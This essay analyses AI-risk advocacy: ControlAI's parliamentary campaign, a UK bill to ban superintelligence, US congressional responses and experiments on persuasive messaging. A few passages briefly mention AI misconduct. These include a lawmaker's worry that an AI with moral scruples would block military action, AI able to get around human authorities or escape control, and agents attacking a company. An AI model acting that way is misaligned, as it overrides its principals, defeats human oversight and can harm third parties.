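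She also advises campaigners to decide in advance which parts of a proposal they could give up. For example, someone who wants a price on carbon may prefer a tax to a market in permits but accept either. On AI, a campaigner might insist that tests be independent but let lawmakers choose which agency runs them.

Her lesson about feedback is more doubtful. When somebody criticises a message, she asks how many people made the criticism, and she demands much more evidence before changing a message she cares about deeply. This helped her when a handful of staff wrongly predicted failure, but if they had been right, it would have made her slow to find out.

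### An assessment from friends of the campaign

ControlAI reported these figures itself and had no comparison group. Members who accept a meeting about AI risk are probably more open to the subject than those who ignore the email. García Martínez also credits outside events, such as the spread of sexualised deepfakes and the visible speed of AI progress. ControlAI wanted to reach every member anyway, so it could have approached them in random order. Any difference between the early and late groups in signatures or parliamentary questions would then have been due to its outreach.

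lgonza and a co-author have compared the campaign with eight others in the UK. They are not independent. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that some ControlAI staff founded, and ControlAI commented on a draft. They say so openly, and they publish enough detail for readers to disagree with them. The table gives four of the nine campaigns, with yearly rates worked out from their totals.

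| Campaign | Supporters | Time taken | Supporters per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 parliamentarians | 16 months | 94 |
| Zero Hour, for a climate and nature bill | 246 parliamentarians | about 5.5 years | 45 |
| People's Pledge, for a referendum on the EU | 87 MPs | about 12 months | 87 |
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, for a climate law | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | 118 |

lgonza and the co-author conclude that ControlAI's campaign is among the fastest and cheapest they found. On cost they have a good case. About three full-time advisers did the work, while Friends of the Earth had a staff of 120 to 150, and its supporters only had to add their names to a parliamentary motion. ControlAI also started with an issue that few politicians had heard of.

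Whether ControlAI gathered support faster than the People's Pledge depends on whether one counts only MPs. About 46 of ControlAI's 125 supporters were MPs, and the others sat in the Lords or in devolved legislatures. The People's Pledge signed up nearly twice as many MPs in less time, although it was helped by a sympathetic press and by Boris Johnson signing within ten days.

The assessment also helps show how much of the result came from briefings. By May 2026, ControlAI had held more than 160 meetings, and about 48.5% of politicians who weren't already supporters signed after one. At that rate, 160 meetings would produce about 78 signatures, so more than a third of the 125 supporters probably signed without a briefing. British subscribers to ControlAI's mailing list sent over 10,000 emails, but these brought in only an estimated five to ten signatures.

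lgonza and the co-author go on to say that giving ControlAI more money is probably among the most cost-effective ways to reduce the risk of extinction. For that to be true, signatures would have to lead to laws, and the laws would have to make AI safer. A comparison of sign-up rates can't establish either.

### From signatures to a bill

Signing a statement is easier for a politician than giving a speech or introducing a bill, so what supporters did next is better evidence of conviction. The House of Lords held two debates on superintelligence and extinction. In February 2026, the Labour peer Hunt argued for an international pause in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*. He cited the head of MI5, the government's AI Security Institute and Dario Amodei, much as García Martínez cites the signatories of the 2023 statement. He also gave reasons of his own, including the danger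 that countries racing to build superintelligence would lose control of their own weapons.

In March, the Labour MP Alex Sobel and 11 co-sponsors from three parties proposed an amendment that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. The government has since rejected such a "kill switch". On 8 September, Sobel introduced a bill, drafted by ControlAI, to ban superintelligence. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), the bill defines superintelligence as AI that could seriously damage national security because it can disable or get around the human authorities. This definition avoids an argument about what intelligence is, but nobody could be sure that a system met it until it was built. That may be why the bill would also restrict "precursors", the resources used to make superintelligence.

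A week later, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government called it the wrong approach. By May, 93 MPs and peers had signed the milder statement, so support at Westminster held up fairly well when the request became a ban. However, the Hugging Face attack happened in between and may have won more support than any briefing did.

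Bills from individual members rarely become law in Britain. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* predicted that one such bill would make little progress after its second reading in the Commons, scheduled for 13 November, because it lacked government backing. By contrast, the Big Ask campaign got a climate bill into the government's own programme within 18 months of launching.

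### Experiments on real lawmakers

The closest study to the subject is Schiff and Schiff (2023), *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*. In late 2021, they worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices. They randomly sent each office a story about AI, expert information or only some background on the think tank. Each kind of email came in two versions, one about technological competition and one about ethics. The competition story was about the rivalry between the United States and China, and the ethics story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software. The emails also invited legislators to an online seminar, and the researchers counted who clicked on the material and who registered for the seminar or attended it.

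Compared with the background email, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories by 34%, a difference too small to favour either. These increases are relative, so if 50 offices in every thousand had engaged with the background email, 64 would have engaged with the expert information and 67 with a story. The ethical emails did as well as the economic ones. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) adds that this was true regardless of party. Offices in well-resourced legislatures engaged more, though those with the fewest staff presumably need the help most.

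The experiment gives campaigners a reason to include a story in an email, but it measured attention, not support. It also took place about a year before ChatGPT appeared. The story it used, Robert Williams's arrest, was true, while campaigners have no true story of a person killed by superintelligence.

*When "Tried and True" Advocacy Strategies Backfire* (2021) reports that stories can also weaken state legislators' support for childcare policies. *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers' attention* (Brennen, 2025) describes five trials, each of 5,946 to 11,212 emails to American policymakers about drug and alcohol use. Policymakers clicked on the fact sheet more often when the sender described her own experience or her reasons for studying the subject. They opened the email, replied and clicked less often when she told somebody else's story. A person who briefs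 lawmakers on AI has no experience of extinction to describe, but she can truthfully explain how she came to worry about it, as García Martínez does.

*The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports the most discouraging evidence for campaigners. In one of its four experiments, a disabled veteran who was well connected in a southern state legislature met legislators in their offices and briefed them on bills to help veterans. A member of the legislature's own staff gave the same information to other legislators. The veteran's briefings had no measurable effect on whether legislators cosponsored the bills, while the staff member's raised cosponsorship by about 4 percentage points. In the other three experiments, lobbyists for colleges in a northern state sent information to around 200 legislators and asked them to tweet their support, again with no measurable effect.

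Zelizer had briefed legislators himself in earlier research, which he describes in the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*. He met about 75 of them on behalf of a caucus, a group of legislators with a shared interest, and discussed with each one four bills chosen at random from 16. A researcher can then compare a legislator's support for the bills she heard about with her support for the others, so her general opinions can't explain the difference.

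Camp and colleagues think that legislators believe nonpartisan staff more readily than advocates. If so, ControlAI's advisers would be at a disadvantage, because they are advocates. But the researchers assigned only 24 legislators to the veteran, so they could easily have missed a modest effect. Those legislators had also heard about veterans' issues many times, while many of García Martínez's had never considered superintelligence, and people may be easier to persuade the first time they hear about an issue. Still, campaigners have good reason to get their information to members through people the members already trust. ControlAI's growth sped up once supporters began to introduce their colleagues, which is consistent with this.

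The setting may matter as well. Camp and colleagues cite another experiment in which lobbyists changed legislators' positions by talking to their staff, but only when they took the staff to dinner. García Martínez learned something similar on a busy day in Parliament, when an MP offered to fetch coffee. She declined because the meeting was running late, but her colleague accepted and later told her that visitors who make time only for their talking points seem to just want a sale.

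### Congress before and after the Hugging Face attack

García Martínez quotes an American advocate, writing online as Mass_Driver, who was shocked by how little congressional offices knew. In December 2024, at least five offices were very surprised to hear that whistleblower laws did not cover employees of AI companies. In February 2025, a member of the House didn't know that people can't learn how a language model works just by looking inside it, and in April the director of a district office asked for material explaining what a data centre is. Mass_Driver was arguing that the field needs more advocates, and probably chose striking cases. Still, they suggest that a briefing may need to explain basics such as data centres before it discusses recursive self-improvement.

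On 16 April 2026, members of a House Oversight subcommittee held a round table with AI executives and academics. According to Rep. Dave Min's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), each lawmaker had a different worry. One asked about federal workers who put sensitive data into chatbots, and another about pornographic images of real people. A third feared that an AI system with moral scruples would stop American forces from killing an enemy. Maxwell Frost, the youngest member of Congress, had no faith in Congress to set sensible limits before "the house is on fire".

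At least some lawmakers were already thinking about extinction three months before the Hugging Face attack. Eli Crane, a Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked the panel whether "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, answered, "I don't think it's going to kill us," but said the government should seriously fund safety research because people need to know much more about how the models work. Several lawmakers also mentioned Mythos, a model that Anthropic had restricted to selected customers because it was good at breaking into computer systems.

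Members asked more pointed questions after the summer. Crane had asked a panel for its opinion, but in September Senator Josh Hawley sent Sam Altman 16 factual questions about the attack and OpenAI's response, with a deadline for answering them. He also called the company's conduct "reckless". *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) also reports that Senator Bernie Sanders planned a closed briefing for members of both parties, with Hinton among the speakers. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed banning superintelligence and pausing other AI development until the country has safety rules. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) links the British and American bills to fears of AI systems escaping human control.

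Ted Cruz's position changed more than most. He had asked Elon Musk about killer robots and had opposed regulation for fear of falling behind China, but by September 2026 he was negotiating an AI safety bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and his fellow Republican John Thune, according to unnamed sources. The sources said the main motive was the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned that the race to build self-improving AI could end in human extinction. If they are right, Coxon's account of why he left his job moved senators more than the attack did, which would fit the finding that policymakers respond to people who tell their own stories. But senators already alarmed by the attack may have been readier to listen to him.

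House Democrats have discussed creating a select committee on AI that could demand documents and testimony, and they will soon have the majority to do so. They would first have to win over colleagues on the committees that already oversee the technology.

ControlAI has been active in Washington since mid-2025. By March 2026 it had briefed 279 lawmakers in several countries and more than 90 congressional offices, and it says it has helped people send over 195,000 messages to elected officials. These figures don't measure results. Messages from the public may work better on some aspects of AI than on others. Schiff found in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* that public discussion drew federal policymakers' attention to AI only when it dealt with the economy.

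The advice to give both parties the same message may also be harder to follow in the United States, because a message that both parties accept this year may be associated with one of them by the next election. AI policy began there as a bipartisan subject. *How new issues become polarized* (Schiff, 2025) examines how partisanship develops, using a survey of 129 state legislators and debates in three states.

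### Lobbyists, money and China

A lawmaker who hears from ControlAI usually hears from technology companies too. In 2024 Meta, Alphabet, Amazon and OpenAI together employed 299 federal lobbyists, by Mass_Driver's count. A briefing also cannot offset a member's fear of losing her seat. Before the 2026 midterm elections, technology companies and investors were raising up to $200 million for two super PACs, groups that may spend unlimited sums on campaigning, to unseat politicians they saw as obstacles to AI development.

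Money may also help people get meetings. In *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, Kalla and Broockman had a political organisation try to arrange meetings between 191 congressional offices and its local members who had donated to campaigns. They found that donations made it easier to see influential officials, which puts a small non-profit that sends cold emails at a disadvantage.

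In the UK, AI companies concentrate on ministers. lgonza and the co-author counted at least 530 ministerial meetings between the AI industry and the government from late 2024 to the end of 2025, compared with roughly one for ControlAI. The department responsible for technology had nearly nine meetings with industry for every one with anyone else. Ministers have good reasons to meet companies, and the count doesn't cover what was said. But ControlAI mostly briefs backbench MPs and peers, who can sign statements and propose amendments but don't decide government policy. This may partly explain how it won over 125 politicians without persuading the government.

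The industry sometimes lobbies for rules. On 9 September 2026, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety requirements and emailed congressional offices urging them to act. This makes it harder to dismiss the danger as something campaigners made up, but a suspicious lawmaker may wonder whether OpenAI wants rules that its smaller rivals can't afford to follow. The Labour MP Darren Jones argues that governments must step in whether or not such warnings are sincere, which is a useful answer for colleagues who can't decide.

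A harder objection to answer is that if the United States stops and China does not, the world will still get a superintelligence, only later and from a government that Americans trust less. Miotti, in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, replies that a superintelligence built anywhere would threaten every country, including the one that built it. He would therefore combine an American ban with international agreements and measures to deter other countries. If he is right about the danger, the United States would gain nothing by winning the race. That still leaves open how to get China to agree and how anyone would detect a secret project, and a senator will hear both questions from her opponents.

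Competition with China can also be an argument for acting. At the April round table, Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, warned that the United States could lose its competitive edge if Congress failed to deal with the national security problems AI raises. A lawmaker who worries most about China may find it easier to support action on those problems than a ban.

Other members think first of their districts. At the same meeting, Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, asked what districts should do to attract AI companies. ControlAI can tell someone like him that it wants other AI development to continue and doesn't support moratoriums on data centres, because they would not deal with the risk of extinction. It should probably say this early in the meeting.

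## Using several messages instead of one

The members of Congress who met AI executives and academics in April 2026 had such different worries that no single message about AI would have interested all of them. McKee has the same difficulty with readers. He said on Clearer Thinking that some people want more concrete detail about how AI could do harm and others want less, so any version will disappoint somebody. He concluded that "it makes sense to put multiple messages out there, hopefully to reach multiple people".

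A portfolio of messages is a set of true, compatible messages about one problem that one or more speakers use to reach different people. For example, a campaign might say, without contradicting itself, that AI could take entry-level jobs, that it could help a terrorist make a biological weapon, and that companies might lose control of it.

Tailoring means choosing which message to show to which audience. A campaign can use several messages without tailoring if it publishes them all and lets people find what interests them.

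Using several messages becomes deceptive when they contradict each other. A campaigner who tells one senator that the United States must build superintelligence before China, and another that nobody should build it, is deceiving at least one of them. She can check for this by asking whether she would sign a single page listing all her messages.

Organisations can divide the work of communicating AI risk without using different messages. ControlAI briefs parliamentarians and MIRI wrote a book for the public, but two organisations can repeat the same message to different audiences. A single organisation can also put out several messages.

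The best-known messages about AI risk only partly complement each other, because Yudkowsky and Soares's near-certainty and McKee's uncertainty can't both be right. Someone who reads both books will see experts contradict each other, which tends to lower credibility. Both books are compatible with the narrower claim that developers can't fully control their systems and that people should act before they become much more capable.

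### What matching can gain

Suppose an audience consists of two equal groups, and a campaign has two messages that change different numbers of minds in each.

| What the campaign does | First group | Second group | Whole audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows everyone message A | 10% | 0% | 5% |
| Shows everyone message B | 2% | 8% | 5% |
| Shows A to the first group and B to the second | 10% | 8% | 9% |

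Matching messages to groups nearly doubles the result because each group responds best to a different message. If message A moved 9% of the second group instead of nobody, it would be the better message for both groups, and matching would gain nothing.

A campaign that can't tell the groups apart could show everyone both messages. If neither message interferes with the other, together they would move about 11.8% of the first group and 8% of the second, or 9.9% overall. That is slightly better than matching, but it takes twice as much of everyone's time.

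In 2022, Ben Tappin, Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues measured the gain from matching ads to viewers in an experiment described in MIT News' *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*. They showed more than 23,000 Americans video ads for either an immigration bill or a universal basic income, then trained a model on the results to predict which ad would work best on whom. Over 5,000 other people then saw a random ad, the ad that had done best overall, or the ad the model picked for them, while a control group saw only basic information.

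Matching the ad to a single trait, such as party, was up to 70% more effective than showing everyone the best ad. If the best ad moved 3% of people, a 70% gain would raise that to 5.1%. Matching on more traits, up to four, made no further difference. The gain varied a lot between the two policies and was smaller in a second experiment that simulated a less common kind of campaign.

Other experiments found no clear gain from tailoring messages. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4 to try to change Americans' minds about immigration or about teachers who express political views in class. About 3,700 people took part across two studies. The AI's messages moved opinions by roughly 2.5 to 4 percentage points, but a message written for the individual was not clearly more persuasive than a generic one, even though the studies were large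 enough to detect a difference of 2 points.

Hackenburg and Margetts ran a similar test in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*. Some people received a message written for their own traits, some received one written for the wrong traits, and others received a generic one. On average, the correctly tailored messages were no more persuasive than the generic message.

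These results may differ because Tappin and his colleagues first found out which ads worked on whom, whereas GPT-4 had to guess from a person's description. A campaigner who decides that young people will care about art and old people about fraud is also guessing. Political ads also often have small and similar effects across people, according to *Does Microtargeting Work?* (Jacobs-Harukawa, 2021), so there is little to gain from matching ads to people.

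The most favourable evidence for personal tailoring uses a weaker measure of persuasion. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* reports four studies in which AI matched political ads to people's personalities. The researchers estimate that better matching would persuade about 2,490 more people in every 100,000. But they counted people as persuaded if they rated the ad's persuasiveness above the middle of a five-point scale, and people can rate an ad as persuasive without changing their minds.

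LSE Impact of Social Sciences' *Nano-targeting or mass appeal* (2025) describes research in which messages targeted at individuals were not uniquely powerful, even on climate policy, where targeting should work well because different groups prefer different policies.

One field experiment suggests that a message rarely reaches an audience it can influence. Haenschen (2022) studied 871,479 people in Texas, some of whom saw Facebook ads on one of four issues before the 2018 elections. Overall, the ads had no detectable effect on turnout. Only the ads on abortion rights and women's healthcare raised it, and only in competitive districts, by 1.66 percentage points, mainly among women. The result makes sense, but testing four messages in two kinds of district involves eight comparisons. If none of the ads had any effect and the comparisons were independent, at least one would still look significant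 at the usual 5% threshold about a third of the time.

One obvious trait that an AI campaigner could use to choose between messages is how much people already know. In a small survey by Kestin and Soares, newcomers and experts seemed to respond differently to the same talk, and a campaigner can easily ask visitors what they have already read.

### Which arguments about AI work

The Centre for Future Generations and the Seismic Foundation, which want to mobilise the public on AI, compared themes directly. In October 2025, they and a partner surveyed 1,063 Americans on 18 messages, three each about jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and extinction. Each person answered 15 questions, choosing the most and least compelling of four messages each time.

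Messages about jobs ranked first overall, followed by children, and extinction ranked last. Older people responded especially well to jobs and children, people aged 25 to 34 to inequality, and Trump voters to weapons. Extinction ranked last or second-last in most groups, though it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Because jobs and children did well in every group, the study only modestly supports the argument that audiences differ. A campaign that talked to everyone about jobs would probably lose little by not tailoring its message.

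The researchers give several reasons why the extinction message did badly. People underestimate how fast exponential growth is, so a scenario in which AI systems rapidly improve one another feels unrealistic. They also remember information better when they can relate it to themselves, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover. The researchers note that, by contrast, many viewers of *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, could remember bombed cities.

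However, the survey asked people to choose between messages and did not measure the effect of each one. If the jobs message would get 35% of people to sign a petition and the extinction message 30%, the extinction message would lose even though it worked nearly as well. The survey also took place nine months before the Hugging Face attack. And concern about jobs may not lead people to support action on superintelligence. In the researchers' focus groups, people cared a lot about their jobs but often saw retraining as their own responsibility. A voter who wants government action may ask for unemployment insurance and have no opinion on superintelligence.

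AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes an informal survey of about 570 Americans, 500 of them in the main round. Participants estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause extinction or leave humanity substantially disempowered, read one of eleven arguments, and then estimated it again. In the main round, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% did not change it. The average rose by about 1.3 percentage points.

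The arguments that raised estimates most described familiar human processes getting out of hand, such as people building catastrophic tools or changing the world too quickly. Arguments about AI as a rival species or as an agent with bad aims came next. This fits the poll in which more Americans feared human misuse of AI than autonomous agents. But each argument had only about 45 readers, so chance could explain much of the ranking.

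The argument from expert opinion did worst, although campaigners use it constantly. One reader of the results suggested that this was because many participants would have learned from it that experts were less worried than they were. It included expert estimates of extinction risk such as 5%, but participants' average estimate was already 24%. The 2023 statement that García Martínez shows to parliamentarians avoids this problem because it gives no figure.

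One of the eleven arguments was a decoy, which said only that AI might contribute a lot to making music. Participants rated it the third most compelling, but it did little to raise their estimates. People's opinion of an argument is a poor guide to its effect. This is also a reason to doubt the survey of 18 messages.

In the first round, the arguments came with counterarguments listed underneath, and 21 people lowered their estimates while only seven raised them. Leaving the counterarguments out would be an easy way to improve the result, but readers who meet them later may feel cheated. It would be fairer to answer each one, though AI Impacts did not test whether that would restore the effect.

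People also have different reasons for rejecting the danger. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* analysed the reasons Americans gave for disagreeing with the 2023 statement on extinction. Some thought other threats were more urgent, 23.4% didn't believe AI would cause extinction, 8.8% thought it would stay under human control, and 5% thought it couldn't do harm, for instance because it isn't sentient. McKee's point that a virus does harm without being conscious addresses only the last of these objections. A communicator who can't ask people why they disagree should prepare an answer to each objection and give the most space to the common ones.

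### Hedging and learning

A campaign may also use several messages because it doesn't know which one is best. Stafford argues in *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor* that campaigners judge an ad by their own reaction and can't tell how it will affect people unlike them. He gives the example of Hillary Clinton's 2016 campaign, whose young and highly political staff may have mistaken what appealed to them for what would appeal to swing voters. People who work on AI risk are at least as unusual. But intuition has some value, since the arguments AI Impacts expected to do worst mostly did.

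Suppose one message would move 8% of the audience and another 2%, but nobody knows which is which. A campaign that picks one and shows it to everyone will move either 8% or 2%, which averages 5%. If it shows each message to half the audience, it will move 5% for certain. Using both messages avoids the worst result but doesn't improve the average.

Hedging can even be a mistake, and a campaign that expects to lose has less reason to do it. For example, a referendum campaign might need to move 6% of voters to win and have two messages, only one of which is strong enough to do that. Showing each message to half the voters guarantees defeat if the average effect is below 6%, while showing everyone one message picked at random gives an even chance of winning.

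Learning which message works better is more valuable. If the campaign tests both messages on a tenth of the audience and finds the better one, it can show that one to everyone else and move 0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 8% = 7.7% of the audience. But this requires someone to assign the messages at random and measure the outcome. Comparing MIRI's book with McKee's doesn't show which approach works, because different people chose to read them.

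American election campaigns already run such tests. *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 146 experiments in which 51 campaigns tested 617 ads on more than 500,000 people. The researchers had access to every experiment in the archive, including those that found nothing. Organisations that warn about AI could keep a similar archive and learn from each other's failures.

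The best message also depends on the goal. In the climate experiment in 63 countries, different interventions did best at changing beliefs, increasing support for policies and getting people to share information. A campaign might therefore use one message to attract attention and another to explain a bill to the people who respond.

### Radical groups and moderate ones

Some campaigners hope that a blunt message will make a measured one sound reasonable. A demand for safety tests may look mild next to a demand for a worldwide ban on superintelligence. Sociologists call this a positive radical flank effect. They call it a negative radical flank effect when extreme allies discredit moderate ones.

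*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) tested the idea in two experiments with 2,772 Americans. In the second, 1,656 people first read about a climate group. Some read that it wanted to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years, others that it wanted to end all use of fossil fuels within a year. The group either held peaceful marches and teach-ins, or damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at their employees' cars. Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate group.

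Support for the moderate group averaged 73.2 out of 100 when the other group used radical tactics and 69.3 when it used peaceful ones. Willingness to act for the moderate group was also higher, at 53.1 compared with 48.9. An experiment on animal rights with 1,116 people gave a similar result, and the effect size for support was about 0.14 in both experiments. Participants seemed to see the moderate group as less extreme by comparison and to identify with it more. The radical group lost support, but support for wider climate policies didn't fall.

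A radical agenda, by contrast, didn't change support for the moderate group in either experiment, although it made people identify with that group somewhat more in the one on animal rights. Yudkowsky and Soares have a radical agenda but peaceful tactics, since they wrote a book and asked readers to vote and protest. The study therefore gives little reason to think that their demand for a ban makes McKee's proposals more popular. It also doesn't justify violence, which would hurt people to raise support in a survey by a few points.

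Even the effect of tactics may be weaker outside an experiment. Participants read about the two groups within minutes, which makes the contrast easy to see. Months later, they might remember only that climate activists throw stones. Opponents can also tell the public that the two groups are the same. Bernie Sanders's ban on superintelligence might make the AI safety bill that Ted Cruz is negotiating look moderate, or it might help lobbyists portray both as attempts to shut down the industry.

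### Trust, repetition and the only book someone reads

The usual objection to a portfolio of messages is that people will notice inconsistencies and stop trusting the campaign. ControlAI gives every party the same message partly for this reason. The objection is decisive when the messages are incompatible, but weaker when they are compatible. A doctor can talk to a smoker about lung cancer and to the smoker's husband about the cost of cigarettes without contradicting herself, and the couple wouldn't feel deceived if they compared notes.

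Tailoring in itself may not put people off. In *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) used a pop-up to warn people that a political ad was tailored to their personality, and the tailored ads still kept a persuasive advantage. This doesn't mean people approve of tailoring.

Using several messages can also dilute a campaign. Suppose people have to see a message three times before they remember it, and a campaign can afford to reach each person three times. Everybody will remember the message if there is only one, but if the campaign picks at random from three messages each time, only one person in nine will see any of them often enough to remember it. Researchers know little about how much this matters in practice. Enos and Fowler (2015) noted that many contacts from a campaign might tire voters, add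 up, or reinforce one another, and that few experiments had tested more than one contact at a time.

A campaign can reduce this problem by giving different reasons for the same request. Someone who hears about jobs on Monday, biological weapons on Wednesday and the Hugging Face attack on Friday may not remember any of them well, but she will have heard the request three times if each message ends with "so somebody independent should test these systems before release".

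Giving one listener several arguments at once also means that a sceptic can attack the weakest and feel he has won, even if the others are good. A speaker with only a few minutes should therefore choose one or two arguments, even if her organisation has a dozen. Several concerns can still fit into one message if they build on each other, as they did in the case for guardrails that Engagious tested.

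McKee expects that the people campaigners want to reach will read only one book about AI, so none of them would see a portfolio of messages. If half the audience in the first example reads message A and the other half reads B, without matching messages to readers, the messages move only 5% of the audience overall, the same as either message alone. A wide choice of books therefore helps only if readers find the one that suits them.

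Friends and relatives can help with that because they know more about a person than an advertiser does, and in Tappin's study knowing one trait was enough. They might give *Uncontrollable* to someone who has never thought about AI, and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* to someone who already follows the subject and wants to know why some people think disaster is nearly certain. Nobody has tested whether this would work better than giving everyone the same book.

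### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

Critics worry that talk of extinction crowds out concern about biased software, fake pornography and lost jobs, taking attention or support away from problems that are already hurting people. They say that newspapers have limited space and lawmakers have limited time. One expert interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that the "wonderful stories" in Tegmark's and Bostrom's books make their subject easy to talk about, but that this doesn't make it the greatest risk. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* calls it unfair that rich countries worry about their own future survival while ignoring people in poorer countries who are suffering now. It also cites a House of Lords report that called fears for human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers,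 but didn't rule out catastrophe.

One version of the objection runs through hype. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) sets it out roughly as follows:

1. Talk of extinction increases hype about AI and investment in it.
2. If it does, it distracts people from the harm AI does today.
3. So talk of extinction distracts people from present harms.

The paper questions both premises. First, ChatGPT could have caused both the investment and the fear, in which case neither caused the other. This reply is too quick, because some founders of AI companies do seem to have learned from Yudkowsky how powerful the technology might become. Second, more investment needn't make people care less about bias. This reply is stronger, because an AI boom also gives journalists more current harms to report.

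Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about existential risk distracts individual people from AI's immediate harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 3,000 people from the United States and the United Kingdom in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Participants read five headlines with short introductions, all on one topic (extinction, present harms or benefits), while a control group read none. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years and how much they would matter.

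People who read about extinction became more convinced that AI could cause a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not become less convinced that it could cause present harms, and in the first experiment they became slightly more convinced of this, by 0.18 points. Every group in the third experiment thought present harms were more likely than existential ones.

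On one measure in the second experiment, however, people who had read about extinction thought present harms would matter less if they happened, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with so many tests a few will look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, the drop just missed the usual threshold for significance. In the third and larger experiment, the same measure rose by 0.11, which chance could easily explain. If reading about extinction does distract people from present harms, the effect is probably small.

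The experiments have other limits. People answered soon after reading, and they could rate every harm highly because raising one rating didn't require lowering another. A newspaper editor or committee chair who gives an hour to extinction must take it from something else. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* likewise notes that the study leaves open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding, expertise and regulatory attention. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes claims only that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

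The evidence about institutions is thinner. At the Bletchley Park summit in 2023, three of the four round tables on risks covered subjects connected to extinction, which looks like crowding out, though the British government argued that other international and national processes were better suited to problems such as bias. President Biden's order on AI, from around the same time, covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. In August 2023, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million, more than its three earlier grants to the group combined. None of this shows what would have happened if nobody had mentioned extinction. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who once made the distraction argument, has since said that he was wrong and that the two camps have often benefited from each other's policy work.

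Many campaigners have the opposite worry, that talking about present harms draws attention away from extinction. Hoes and Gilardi's result doesn't settle this, because the effect may not be the same in both directions. Legislators who have passed a law on deepfakes may feel that they have dealt with AI. Soares thinks such measures would do nothing to stop a superintelligence. The survey of 18 messages doesn't resolve this concern, because people who chose the jobs messages weren't asked whether they would support limits on advanced AI.

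Some present harms from AI could make a catastrophe more likely. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the damage today's AI does to society and politics may worsen other threats to humanity. For example, a country whose citizens can't agree on basic facts may handle a pandemic badly. A campaigner who accepts this argument can discuss misinformation as part of the case for taking catastrophic risk seriously.

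Whether the two concerns compete also depends on what campaigners ask for. Some policies would mostly address one concern, such as a ban on superintelligence to prevent extinction or a right to appeal when a biased program refuses someone a loan. But a law requiring AI companies to report serious incidents could cover both a chatbot that encouraged a child to harm himself and a swarm of agents that attacked another company.
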